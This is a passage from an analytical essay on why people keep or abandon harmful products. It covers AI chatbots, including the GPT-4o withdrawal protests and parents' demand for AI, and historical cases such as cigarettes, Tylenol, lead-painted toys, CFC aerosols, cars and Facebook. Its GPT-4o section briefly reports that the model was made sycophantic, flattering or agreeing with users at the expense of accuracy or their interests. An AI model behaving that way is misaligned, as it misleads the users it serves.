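Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage resignation, for example by burying what they do in jargon. Companies can also make it harder to stop using a product. For *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024), researchers posed as teenagers on 17 of the biggest platforms and recorded 583 examples of designs that prolong use. Some of these put obstacles in the way of users trying to end a session. The study did not measure how well the designs worked.

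A resigned user looks like one who doesn't care. One way to tell them apart is to make refusing easy. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by most estimates a majority of users refused. Many of them must have spent years using apps that tracked them.

People may be resigned to AI, since most people in the King's College London survey thought it would be hard to avoid. Resignation may also make harmful products harder to fix than habit does, because people who think nothing will change have little reason to complain or leave. People who can't stop scrolling may still complain loudly.

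### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

People who are attached to a product may not want to give it up, even when others think it is harming them. The best-documented AI example is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model more *sycophantic*, or more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

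On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers. Later that month Adam Raine's parents filed their lawsuit over GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back.

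*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person used it as a "partner in my creative business". Another wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Switching was hard for these two users for different reasons. The first had lost prompts and working methods built around one model's quirks, and could rebuild them elsewhere with enough time. The second could not switch, because no other model would be Rui. Lai found few accounts of people moving to a rival service. Protest was the only option left for users who could not leave.

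Some companion-app users have managed to move to another service. When the app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, while others mourned it as a death, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai describes. Their reaction depended partly on whether they saw the companion as a personality that could move to another app or as part of Soulmate itself. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users also felt that their companion had died, even though the app still worked.

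Attachment this strong seems to be rare. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and OpenAI said before the final retirement that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is misleadingly low because it is a share of all users, including people on free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% was several hundred thousand people.

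Hirschman expected voice, his term for customers' complaints, to push a firm into fixing its faults. In August 2025, complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, a model that critics thought too agreeable, because the complaints came from users who missed it. Users whom the model had harmed by agreeing too readily might not have known it, and they had no campaign of their own.

### Parents who would ban what they buy

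A majority of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to a Pew survey reported by Fortune (2026). *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports what may be the most direct test of whether information about a harm reduces demand for AI. In the study, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent answered for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

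The more teenagers used AI, the more parents would pay. Their average bid rose by about $11, or more than 60%, between the lowest and highest levels of use. As in the TikTok experiment, parents had no reason to misstate how much they were willing to pay.

About half the parents also read that high school students who had studied with GPT later scored nearly 20% lower on a reasoning test taken without it. These parents came to expect AI to damage reasoning skills, while the others still expected it to help. The warning also raised the share who would prefer that no student could use AI from 44% to 57%, but it had almost no effect on what parents would pay.

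Parents might have bid more because they took other families' use as a sign that AI was good. The researchers tested this in a later experiment by telling some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The higher figure did not significantly change parents' opinion of the product or their support for a ban. Fear of falling behind fits the results better. When asked why they allowed something they wanted to ban, parents mentioned this fear more than any other reason, though only about 20% did so.

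The warning was also brief, and everyone in the main experiment had just read that AI improves performance in writing and language. In a second experiment, which left out that statement, the warning affected demand somewhat more, but still not much. Parents also answered all four situations together, which may have encouraged them to give different amounts. And they were bidding for a premium plan when nearly all their teenagers had already tried AI, so the bids don't show what would make a family stop using AI.

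Allcott and colleagues describe an American campaign, Wait Until 8th, in which parents pledge not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no family has to commit alone.

A similar pledge about AI would be harder to keep. Parents can see whether a classmate has a phone, but not whether he used a chatbot on his essay. Teenagers also compete for university places with people far beyond their own school.

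Schools could set a common rule, but Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that policies and teacher training had lagged behind the spread of AI. Pressure from other families matters most where there is no rule and each family decides alone. Many parents would accept something milder than a ban. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 58% of parents wanted material on responsible AI use in all classes, though the question was about how to teach it, not whether to allow AI.

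### Orders from above

An employee may have even less choice. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected them all to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. That August, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools when he told them to and had no good reason.

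Some of the growth in Gallup's figures for AI use at work must come from instructions like these, though we can't tell from the figures how much. An employee who sees the AI make a serious mistake can check its work more carefully, but she could lose her job if she refuses to use it. The employer decides whether to cancel the contract, and it will notice a lost client much sooner than junior staff no longer learning to write. Her manager also has to pass on her complaint before it can reach the developer.

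Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports the researchers' suggestion that fear of falling behind may also lead companies to overinvest in AI. This extends their argument beyond their experiments, which tested only parents. The graduate student who said that "somebody else is" using AI was describing the same fear from a worker's perspective.

Competition at work is a collective trap only if the people competing would prefer that nobody used AI. Some translators or illustrators might well say they would. But their customers could still benefit from getting the work faster and cheaper, and an agreement among firms to avoid AI would closely resemble a cartel. The case for a common limit is stronger in schools, because the limit is meant to protect the same students it restrains.

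The method from the TikTok experiment would also work for AI in the workplace. Researchers could ask employees how much extra pay they would want to go without AI for a month while their colleagues kept using it, and then how much they would want if the whole profession stopped. A large gap between the two answers would be a sign of pressure from others.

### Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving AI

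Most people can leave any one chatbot far more easily than they can leave Instagram. TikTok loses much of its appeal if a user's friends leave, but a chatbot answers questions just as well if none of them use it. Trying a rival usually takes no more than opening another tab, as Teddy did when ChatGPT got stuck. People with a companion like Rui are an exception, and there may be more exceptions as chatbots store longer records of their users' lives.

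This should help to correct a fault that only one chatbot has, provided users notice it, but it does much less about a fault that all chatbots share. Suppose a user values her chatbot at 100, a rival at 95 and doing without AI at 50, and that switching takes no effort. Her chatbot then develops a fault whose expected harm to her is 20. It is now worth 80 to her, so she moves to the rival. If the rival has the same fault, it is worth only 75 to her, so she stays. She would give up AI only if doing without it were worth more than 80 to her, and doing without it is worth less the more her classmates or competitors use AI. Neither company loses a customer, so neither has a reason to fix the fault.

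## What did smokers do when cigarettes were shown to cause cancer?

Every brand of cigarette could cause cancer, so smokers could not escape the danger by changing brands. When news of the link with lung cancer spread in the United States in the early 1950s, Americans cut back for two years and then smoked more than ever. Many switched to cigarettes that looked safer. Smoking fell a long way, but it took decades, and news about the harm was only one of the causes.

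### A dip and a rebound

According to *Consumption Data*, a table from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes each in 1900 and 3,886 in 1952, or more than ten a day, counting nonsmokers. Around that time, *Reader's Digest* and other magazines were reporting studies that linked smoking to cancer, and in 1953 researchers showed that condensed cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice. Consumption per adult fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954, but by 1958 it had risen above its 1952 level.

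A second shock came on 11 January 1964, when Surgeon General Luther Terry released an expert committee's report on smoking. The committee estimated that average smokers were nine to ten times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Cigarette consumption fell by 3.5% that year but had regained more than half of the loss by 1966.

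| Year | Cigarettes per adult | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 3,886 | Last year before the first dip |
| 1954 | 3,546 | Second year of wide publicity about cancer |
| 1963 | 4,345 | Peak |
| 1964 | 4,194 | Surgeon General's report |
| 1966 | 4,287 | Warning labels appear on packets |
| 1970 | 3,985 | Last year of free airtime for anti-smoking messages |
| 1973 | 4,148 | Last yearly rise |
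| 1987 | 3,197 | |
| 2004 | 1,814 | |

*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews statistical studies of events that publicized the dangers of smoking. Cigarette consumption typically fell by about 3 to 8% in the year of the event. Many of the researchers judged the effect temporary, but others thought some events had lowered demand permanently.

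The yearly totals can't settle this disagreement, because smoking was already increasing. Suppose adults in a country smoke 4,000 cigarettes a year each, the figure rises by 2% annually, and a report then permanently cuts smoking to 5% below what it would have been. Consumption would drop to 3,876 in the first year but be back above 4,000 by the third, so the report's effect would look temporary.

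Repeated messages may have reduced smoking more than a single piece of news did. In 1967 the broadcasting regulator ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption fell in each of the next few years. Estimates of how much the messages reduced consumption range from zero to 14%. A ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in 1971, which also ended the stations' duty to air anti-smoking messages. By 1973 consumption had risen by 4%. One economist calculated that the advertisements had raised annual consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult while the anti-smoking messages had lowered it by 531, and that ending both had therefore increased smoking. Other analysts found no evidence that the ban had backfired.

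Americans bought 524 billion cigarettes in 1963 and 640 billion in 1981. Total sales rose even though each adult smoked less on average, because the adult population grew faster than consumption per adult fell.

### Cigarettes that looked safer

Smokers changed what they smoked much faster than how much they smoked. Filter cigarettes had been on sale since the 1930s but had only 1% of the market in 1952. Their share rose to 9% in 1954 and 38% in 1957, and by 1960 they dominated the market. Smokers made a similar shift to low-tar cigarettes in the 1970s. The market share of these cigarettes rose from 4% in 1970 to 23% in 1977 and 56% in 1981. In 1977, companies were spending half their advertising money on them.

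The previous section's example of two chatbots with the same fault shows why this was good business. If the rival's maker convinces the user that it has removed the fault, she will value the rival at 95 and her own chatbot at only 80, so she will switch even if the claim is false.

Smokers could not check such claims for themselves. The tar figure for each brand came from a machine that smoked cigarettes in a standard way. Many low-tar brands had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. As *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* explains, people often covered the holes with their fingers. They also made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more cigarettes. For example, a woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and gets 20 milligrams of tar from each takes in 400 milligrams a day. If she switches to a brand rated at 10 milligrams, she would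 expect to take in 200. But if she draws 16 milligrams from each cigarette and smokes 25 a day, she still takes in 400.

Public health officials also hoped that these cigarettes would help. In 1968 a government office published a pamphlet for people who didn't want to quit, which first suggested choosing a brand with less tar and nicotine. The Surgeon General's 1989 report still described the overall health effect of filters and low tar as unknown. By 2014 the evidence looked worse. The US health department's *Health Consequences of Smoking, Surgeon General fact sheet* states that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer than smokers in 1964, even though they smoked fewer cigarettes. It attributes an increase in one common type of lung cancer to changes in the design and composition of cigarettes, and adds that ventilated filters may have contributed by encouraging people to inhale more vigorously.

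Some studies had found that people who smoked filter cigarettes were less likely to get lung cancer. *Illusion of filtration* objects that these studies did not adjust for other features of the cigarettes, such as how much tobacco they contained. A filter cigarette with less tobacco could be less harmful than an unfiltered one even if the filter did nothing.

Cigarette companies responded to smokers' fears by changing the product. But smokers could choose cigarettes only by what they could see, which was a filter and a number on the packet. The companies could infer from rising sales that smokers felt reassured, but not whether fewer of them would get cancer. Similarly, if chatbot users dislike false statements but can't spot most of them, a developer may win them back with a humbler tone or a prominent disclaimer without reducing the error rate.

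Switching to low-tar brands may also have kept people smoking. The 1989 report raised the possibility that some smokers would have quit if these brands had not been available, in which case the new cigarettes could have caused extra deaths. Nobody had measured how many smokers this applied to.

### How the companies organised doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the major tobacco companies met to agree on a response to the cancer studies. John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm advising them, Hill & Knowlton, persuaded them that it was better to fund science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and published a "Frank Statement" in newspapers across the country declaring their commitment to public health. In 1954 they hired Clarence Cook Little, a well-known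 scientist, to lead the committee, and he publicly questioned the evidence.

The CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) describes how the tobacco industry used a real scientific disagreement. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so the evidence came from comparing smokers with non-smokers. Some scientists thought such comparisons could not prove causation without an experiment or a known biological mechanism. The companies adopted this standard, which allowed them to keep calling for more research however many studies agreed.

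Many people had heard the news without accepting it. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83% had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% thought it did. Twelve years later, more than 60% of smokers in a government survey agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The industry's campaign probably accounts for some of this doubt, though smokers also had their own reasons to hope the studies were wrong.

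Magazines that depended on cigarette advertising had a reason to avoid writing about smoking and health. One study found that magazines with an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38% less likely to run stories on the subject than magazines with none. After the broadcast ban pushed cigarette advertising into print, a sample of major magazines cut their coverage of the subject by 65%.

Doctors were harder to mislead, and they gave up smoking much sooner. About 60% of American doctors smoked in 1949, and that rate had halved by 1964. Among all adults, smoking fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 24.7% in 1997, according to MMWR's *Achievements in Public Health* (1999), which is less than a halving in 32 years. Doctors could read the studies, and some were treating smokers who had fallen ill. Their example shows that large numbers of people could quit an addictive product once they believed it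 was dangerous. But doctors also had a professional reputation to protect, so better information alone might not have worked as well on everyone else.

### How much would Americans have smoked otherwise?

In 1987, 23 years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, cigarette consumption per adult was only 26% below its peak. The health economist Kenneth Warner argued that this figure understated the response, because the right comparison was with how much people would have smoked if nobody had discovered the danger.

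To estimate this, Warner built a statistical model relating cigarette consumption per adult in each year from 1947 to 1987 to the price of cigarettes, the previous year's consumption (a stand-in for addiction) and several measures of anti-smoking activity. He then added the reduction the model attributed to anti-smoking activity back to each year's actual consumption, carrying the effects forward because less smoking in one year meant less in the next. He estimated that consumption in 1987 would have been 79% higher without the campaign. The estimate rises to 89% if real prices would also have stayed constant after 1963, on the theory that states had raised cigarette taxes partly because of the health evidence. Based on the CDC's figure of 3,197 cigarettes per adult, consumption would have been roughly 5,700 under the first estimate and 6,000 under the second.

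When the model carries effects forward, its result depends heavily on what share of a change in smoking carries over to the next year. Suppose a lasting anti-smoking measure cuts consumption by 100 cigarettes per adult in its first year. If half of any change carries over, the cut eventually grows to 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200 cigarettes a year. If 80% carries over, it grows to 500.

Warner's "campaign" was also very broad. It covered publicity, changing social norms and even the industry's response, so the 79% doesn't isolate the effect of learning that smoking causes cancer. An estimate from this kind of model can also include the effects of any other gradual change that made smoking less popular over the same years.

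The estimate that Americans would have smoked 6,000 cigarettes each assumes that smoking would have kept spreading, and no one has ever observed consumption that high. Warner had reason to expect the spread to continue because women had taken up smoking two or three decades after men, and their smoking rate was still rising in the early 1960s. Warner and his colleague Murt estimated that, without the campaign, 50% of women born in the 1930s would have been smoking in 1975. The actual figure was 42%, so the campaign's estimated effect was larger than the small drop from 44% in 1965 suggests.

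From similar estimates for men and women born in each decade, Warner calculated that 56 million Americans smoked in 1985 and that 91 million would have done so otherwise. This fits his first estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he made both estimates and many of the assumptions behind the second were judgement calls. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* recommends treating the result as evidence that the effect was substantial, without relying on the exact numbers.

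Simpler figures support that conclusion. At the age when smoking was most common in each generation, 70% of American men born in the 1920s smoked, compared with 58% of those born in the 1940s and 42% of those born in the 1950s. Warner also estimated that the campaign had the largest effect on the youngest groups, many of whom had not started smoking by 1964. This fits domestication theory's prediction that publicity about a harm mostly affects people who have not yet started. Much of the response to the cancer studies therefore came from people who never became customers, and no company could have learned about it by asking smokers why they quit.

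### What kept smoking falling

Consumption per adult has fallen in nearly every year since 1973, long after the link with cancer stopped being news. Higher taxes were one reason. In 1983 the federal tax doubled to 16 cents a packet and consumption fell by 6.7%, nearly twice the drop in 1964. Other things changed that year too, but a tax, unlike a warning, works on smokers who don't believe the science.

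In the early 1970s, non-smokers also began to demand the right to breathe clean air, though they had little evidence then that other people's smoke did more than annoy them. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and by 1988 more than 300 communities had passed similar laws. Strong evidence that second-hand smoke caused disease arrived only in the 1980s. It undercut the argument that smoking was a private choice, and it gave people who didn't buy cigarettes a reason to demand action. The women and children in Grok's sexualised images were likewise harmed by other people's use of a product.

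It is less clear that the early restrictions reduced smoking. Warner found that smoking fell as laws spread after 1973, but he thought both reflected a growing dislike of smoking. Another study suggested that places where people already smoked less were more likely to pass such laws. Better evidence comes from a federal programme in the 1990s that spent about $117 million over seven years helping 17 states promote smoke-free places, raise tobacco taxes, counter tobacco advertising and limit children's access. Smoking fell more in those states than in the others, though the difference was modest.

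Smokers' own lawsuits failed for decades. In the 1990s the states sued instead, to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. A 1998 settlement required the tobacco companies to pay $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and open their internal documents to the public. The companies raised their prices, and in 1999 consumption per adult fell by 7.6%, the largest drop since 1932. The documents also helped destroy the industry's credibility by showing that it had denied nicotine was addictive while knowing that it was.

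The campaign's estimated effect on deaths also grew over time. According to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*, tobacco control prevented 11% of the premature deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused in the first decade after 1964, and 48% between 2004 and 2012. Part of the increase is due to delay, since someone who quit in 1970 might otherwise have died in 1995. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates that without the policies adopted after 1993, the share of men who used only cigarettes would have been 35% higher in 2017. Both results come from models and, like Warner's, depend on assumptions about what would have happened without these measures.

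By 2025 only 9.1% of American adults smoked cigarettes, while 6.7% used electronic cigarettes (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*). An anti-smoking campaigner quoted in Fortune (2026) said that recent cuts had eliminated the CDC's smoking office and its advertising campaign. If smoking stops falling over the next few years, that would suggest the decline still depended on such efforts.

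### How far the comparison with AI goes

Smokers are a poor guide to how quickly AI users would leave a harmful product, because nicotine is addictive and people who stop using a chatbot don't go through physical withdrawal. Many smokers must have believed the warnings, tried to quit and failed. The Surgeon General's committee called smoking a habit rather than an addiction in 1964, and no Surgeon General's report declared cigarettes addictive until 1988.

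Smoking also does most of its damage decades after a person starts. A smoker in 1954 could learn almost nothing about her risk of cancer from feeling well, so she had to rely on what scientists and tobacco companies told her. By contrast, a lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case may find out the same week. Smoking is more like the slow harms of AI, such as the loss of skills that worried many of the graduate students, because users may notice these only after years of feeling that the product works well.

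Cigarettes gave people pleasure and relieved their craving, but had little practical use. Health officials could therefore aim to end smoking altogether and treat every fall in consumption as progress. Few people want to end the use of AI, which also helps users write, program and find information. For most of AI's harms, making products safer while keeping them as useful would be better than reducing their use.

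A safer product is more plausible for AI than it was for cigarettes. Nobody has found a way to burn tobacco without producing carcinogens, but developers can make a chatbot that invents fewer facts and test whether they have succeeded. Slow harms are harder to test for. Researchers established the danger of smoking by following smokers and non-smokers for years while both groups' habits stayed much the same. A developer may replace a chatbot several times before a study that long ends, and by then people who have never used a chatbot may be hard to find.

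## Why do some harmful products lose their users while others keep them?

Whether people quickly give up a harmful product seems to depend less on how bad the harm is than on what they can use instead. Buyers have abandoned some products within months of learning about a harm. Americans stopped buying Tylenol capsules in 1982, bought fewer toys in 2007, and moved away from some aerosol sprays before the government banned them. But smokers took decades to give up cigarettes, and Americans kept driving in the 1920s while cars killed thousands of people a year. They also kept using Facebook after a scandal over their data.

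### A poisoned painkiller

In autumn 1982, someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's best-selling painkiller, killing seven people in the Chicago area. The company recalled 31 million bottles. According to TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, and most of its users told a pollster they would probably never go back to the capsules. A year later, the brand had regained more than 80% of its old share.

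The fall overstates how many people chose to leave, because the recall took the capsules off the shelves. The recovery also doesn't prove that the people in the poll changed their minds, since they could have bought Tylenol tablets.

Buyers gave up almost nothing by switching from Tylenol. The same shops stocked rival brands of the same drug, and the makers of two of them, Anacin-3 and Datril, soon ran advertising campaigns about safety. Both makers reported some gains, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. Fear that the next bottle might contain poison was also enough to make buyers switch, even if they didn't think Johnson & Johnson was at fault.

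Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson lost far more in stock-market value than the 1982 Tylenol poisonings directly cost it. The company introduced tamper-proof containers and advertised heavily. Maloney (1999), in *Brand Names*, estimated that a year of that advertising cost about as much as the company had lost in stock-market value. Customers came back, but we can't tell from the sales figures whether the safer packaging or the advertising persuaded them. After another fatal poisoning in 1986, the company stopped selling the capsules over the counter.

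### Lead paint on toys

American regulators announced 82 toy recalls in 2007, up from 38 the year before. About half involved lead, which can damage a child's developing brain, and 95% involved toys made in China. Parents could discover a choking hazard by watching a child play, but they couldn't see lead, so they depended on the recalls and the news to learn about it.

Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that Christmas sales of toys for infants and preschoolers were almost 13% lower in 2007 than in 2006. The fall was 25% after they adjusted for how well toys had sold at the start of each year. They could not rule out a weaker economy as part of the cause, but sales of books held steady and sales of video games rose by about 43%.

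Manufacturers with no recalls also had Christmas sales about 25% lower than in 2005. Parents seem to have judged the danger partly by how much a toy looked like the recalled ones. After the company RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains, its sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other companies' fell by 42.9%. When Mattel recalled figures of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer, its sales of Dora figures fell by 53%, but other companies' sales of different kinds of Dora toys, including umbrellas and electronic games, rose by over 40%.

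This did little to push any one company to correct its mistakes. Mattel had 12 recalls, but its adjusted Christmas sales fell by 18%, less than the market as a whole, perhaps because it sold so many kinds of toys. A company that had paid for careful testing could lose more sales than one that had not. But industry-wide losses give an industry a reason to accept common rules, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that cut the lead allowed in paint on toys from 600 parts per million to 90.

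The response also depended on publicity. When a recall produced more than 100 news articles within a month, the manufacturer's sales of that kind of toy were about 35% lower. Recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. But all the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so something else about Mattel may explain part of the difference.

In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. Freedman and colleagues found no increase in the share of toy sales from other countries. Almost all toys for this age group were made in China, so parents who wanted to avoid them had few alternatives.

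### Aerosol cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellant in many cans of hairspray and deodorant, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975. The magazine Resources attributed the fall to bad publicity. All of it took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30%.

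In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's case against CFCs for lack of evidence, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The federal ban on most CFC aerosols began only in October 1978. By then, CFC releases from aerosols had already fallen 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978).

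These figures measure gas, so they can't show how much of the change came from shoppers. Some people switched to roll-on deodorants or pump sprays. Others kept buying the same brand after its maker changed the propellant. SC Johnson, which makes household cleaners, announced in June 1975 that it had removed CFCs from all its production lines, against an industry executive's advice to wait for a longer study. Oregon banned CFC sprays that same month, and other makers could see that more bans might follow.

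Shoppers gave up aerosols because they lost almost nothing by switching, even though no buyer could feel the harm and one person's deodorant made no measurable difference to the ozone layer. If an aerosol is worth 100 to a shopper and a pump spray is worth 99, a concern worth 2 is enough to make her switch. Unlike cigarette filters, which mostly eased smokers' worry, replacing the gas in aerosols removed the danger to the ozone layer.

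### How cars took over the street

According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of the fight over who belonged in city streets, traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. About three in four people killed in city traffic were on foot. Many were children, who had always played in the street. Cities held parades with floats that showed cars as demons, and parents dedicated monuments to children killed by drivers.

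Most of these victims weren't driving, so they couldn't respond by giving up a car. They and their neighbours demanded limits on drivers instead. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and other businesses paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly.

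Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote frightened the industry into changing public ideas about who was to blame for accidents. It promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an ignorant country person. In safety campaigns, when people crossed in the wrong place, Boy Scouts handed them cards saying they were jaywalking. A manufacturers' association gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, analysed the completed forms and sent back its own statistics on fault. Before the first forms came in, one of its leaders had declared that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate had noticed a new fashion for attributing 70 to 90% of accidents to jaywalking.

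In January 1925, Los Angeles introduced rules that required pedestrians to use crosswalks on downtown streets. The rules were drafted for a commission dominated by car interests. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them. Other cities copied the rules.

A company can therefore keep its users despite a visible harm if it persuades people to blame the victim. But the car industry did not have to trick everyone into wanting cars. Norton cites the historian Scott Bottles, who concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose the car over mass transit. The Cincinnati result fits both accounts, because the campaign was lopsided but many voters may also have disliked the idea of a slow car.

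### When one person's exit makes no sense

A family that gave up its car in 1915 could still take the streetcar and walk to the shops. As the family's neighbours began to drive, the streetcar lost passengers and ran less often, and shops moved to places with parking. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes how Americans had to tear down and rebuild parts of many cities to make room for cars. Each change made life without a car harder, even for people who had never wanted one.

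Suppose a car is worth 70 to every family in a town, after allowing for the risk of a crash. Living without one is worth 90 − 60s, where s is the share of other families who drive. If 20% of them drive, living without a car is worth 78, so a family is better off selling its car. If 80% drive, it is worth only 42, so the family is better off keeping it. The two choices are equally good when a third of the other families drive. If everyone drives, each family gets 70, which is less than the 90 it would get if no one did, but a family that gives up its car alone gets only 30.

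If a car were worth 120 instead, every family would gain from the town's switch to cars, and a family that quit alone would still fall to 30. So a whole community's reliance on a product doesn't show whether the product is good or bad for the community.

Dependence on cars looks like the collective trap that TikTok users described, but it is harder to undo. If every student on a campus deleted TikTok, they could all enjoy a campus without it the next day, but if every family in a town sold its car, the town would still have no streetcar and the shops would still be five miles away.

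Giving up driving doesn't remove the danger either, because a former driver still has to walk across streets full of other people's cars.

People who couldn't give up a product could still complain about it. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and in 1966 Congress authorised federal safety standards for new cars. Cars became much safer without losing their users. Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, while the total distance Americans drove more than tripled. The standards explain only part of this fall, because the death rate had already been falling for decades, and better roads, medical care and drink-driving laws also helped.

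### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) surveyed US adults about two months later. Of those who used Facebook, 54% had changed their privacy settings in the past year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted it.

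Facebook's daily use in the United States and Canada hardly changed after the scandal. Facebook (2019) reported 184 million daily users there at the end of 2017, 185 million in each of the next three quarters, and 189 million in the autumn of 2019. In Europe it lost about 3 million daily users in the quarter after the scandal, which its finance chief blamed on a new European privacy law, according to VentureBeat. Worldwide, it had 1.66 billion daily users in December 2019, up 9% in a year, with much of the growth in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. Its annual revenue rose from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $70.7 billion in 2019.

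Both sets of figures can be right. If 42% of users each take one four-week break during the year, only about 3% are away on an average day. Someone who deletes the app can still visit the website. Facebook also counted members as daily users if they only opened Messenger, its chat app, so someone who deleted Facebook in disgust but still used Messenger every day was still counted.

Pew's figures may also overstate the reaction to the scandal, because Pew asked about the previous twelve months, most of which came before the news broke. But it surveyed only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone who had left for good.

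Users had little reason to feel personally harmed. An analyst quoted by Firstpost said he had yet to read of "a single person" harmed by the breach. *Should I Stay or Should I Leave?* reports interviews with ten students about the scandal. All were concerned about their privacy, but none left Facebook permanently over it, and many saw giving up personal data as a condition of using social media. A rival site with better privacy would have been of little use to them without their friends on it.

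In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, a record for a privacy case but less than the company's revenue for one month.

### Which conditions separate the cases?

The table compares the five cases. Some entries are judgements, especially those about habit.

| | Tylenol | Toys | CFC aerosols | Cars | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users did | Left, then returned | Bought fewer for at least one Christmas | Switched | Stayed | Mostly stayed |
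| Speed of harm | Hours | Months or years | Decades | Instant | Unclear |
| Ease of blaming the product | Easy | Easy after a recall | Hard without scientists | Easy at first, then disputed | Hard |
| Close substitutes | Other painkillers | Other kinds of toy | Pumps, roll-ons, other gases | Streetcars, then few | None with the same friends |
| Habit | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Shared infrastructure | None | None | None | Roads, suburbs, parking | Friends' accounts |
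| Who acted | Buyers, manufacturer, regulators | Buyers, regulators, Congress | Buyers, manufacturers, states, then federal agencies | Protesters, industry, later Congress | Some users, regulators |

Neither how quickly a product did harm nor how easily people could blame it explains whether it kept its users. People kept driving cars even though crashes killed instantly and anyone could see what a car had done to a child. They stopped buying lead paint and CFCs even though nobody could see the lead or the thinning ozone layer without an expert's help, and the cancers that CFCs threatened to cause were decades away.

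Three conditions are associated with people leaving a harmful product: close substitutes, weak habits and no shared infrastructure tying them to it. The people who left also kept the benefit the product had given them. Tylenol buyers still treated their headaches, and aerosol buyers still used deodorant. Drivers could switch from a Ford to a Chevrolet just as easily, but that would not have made the streets safer.

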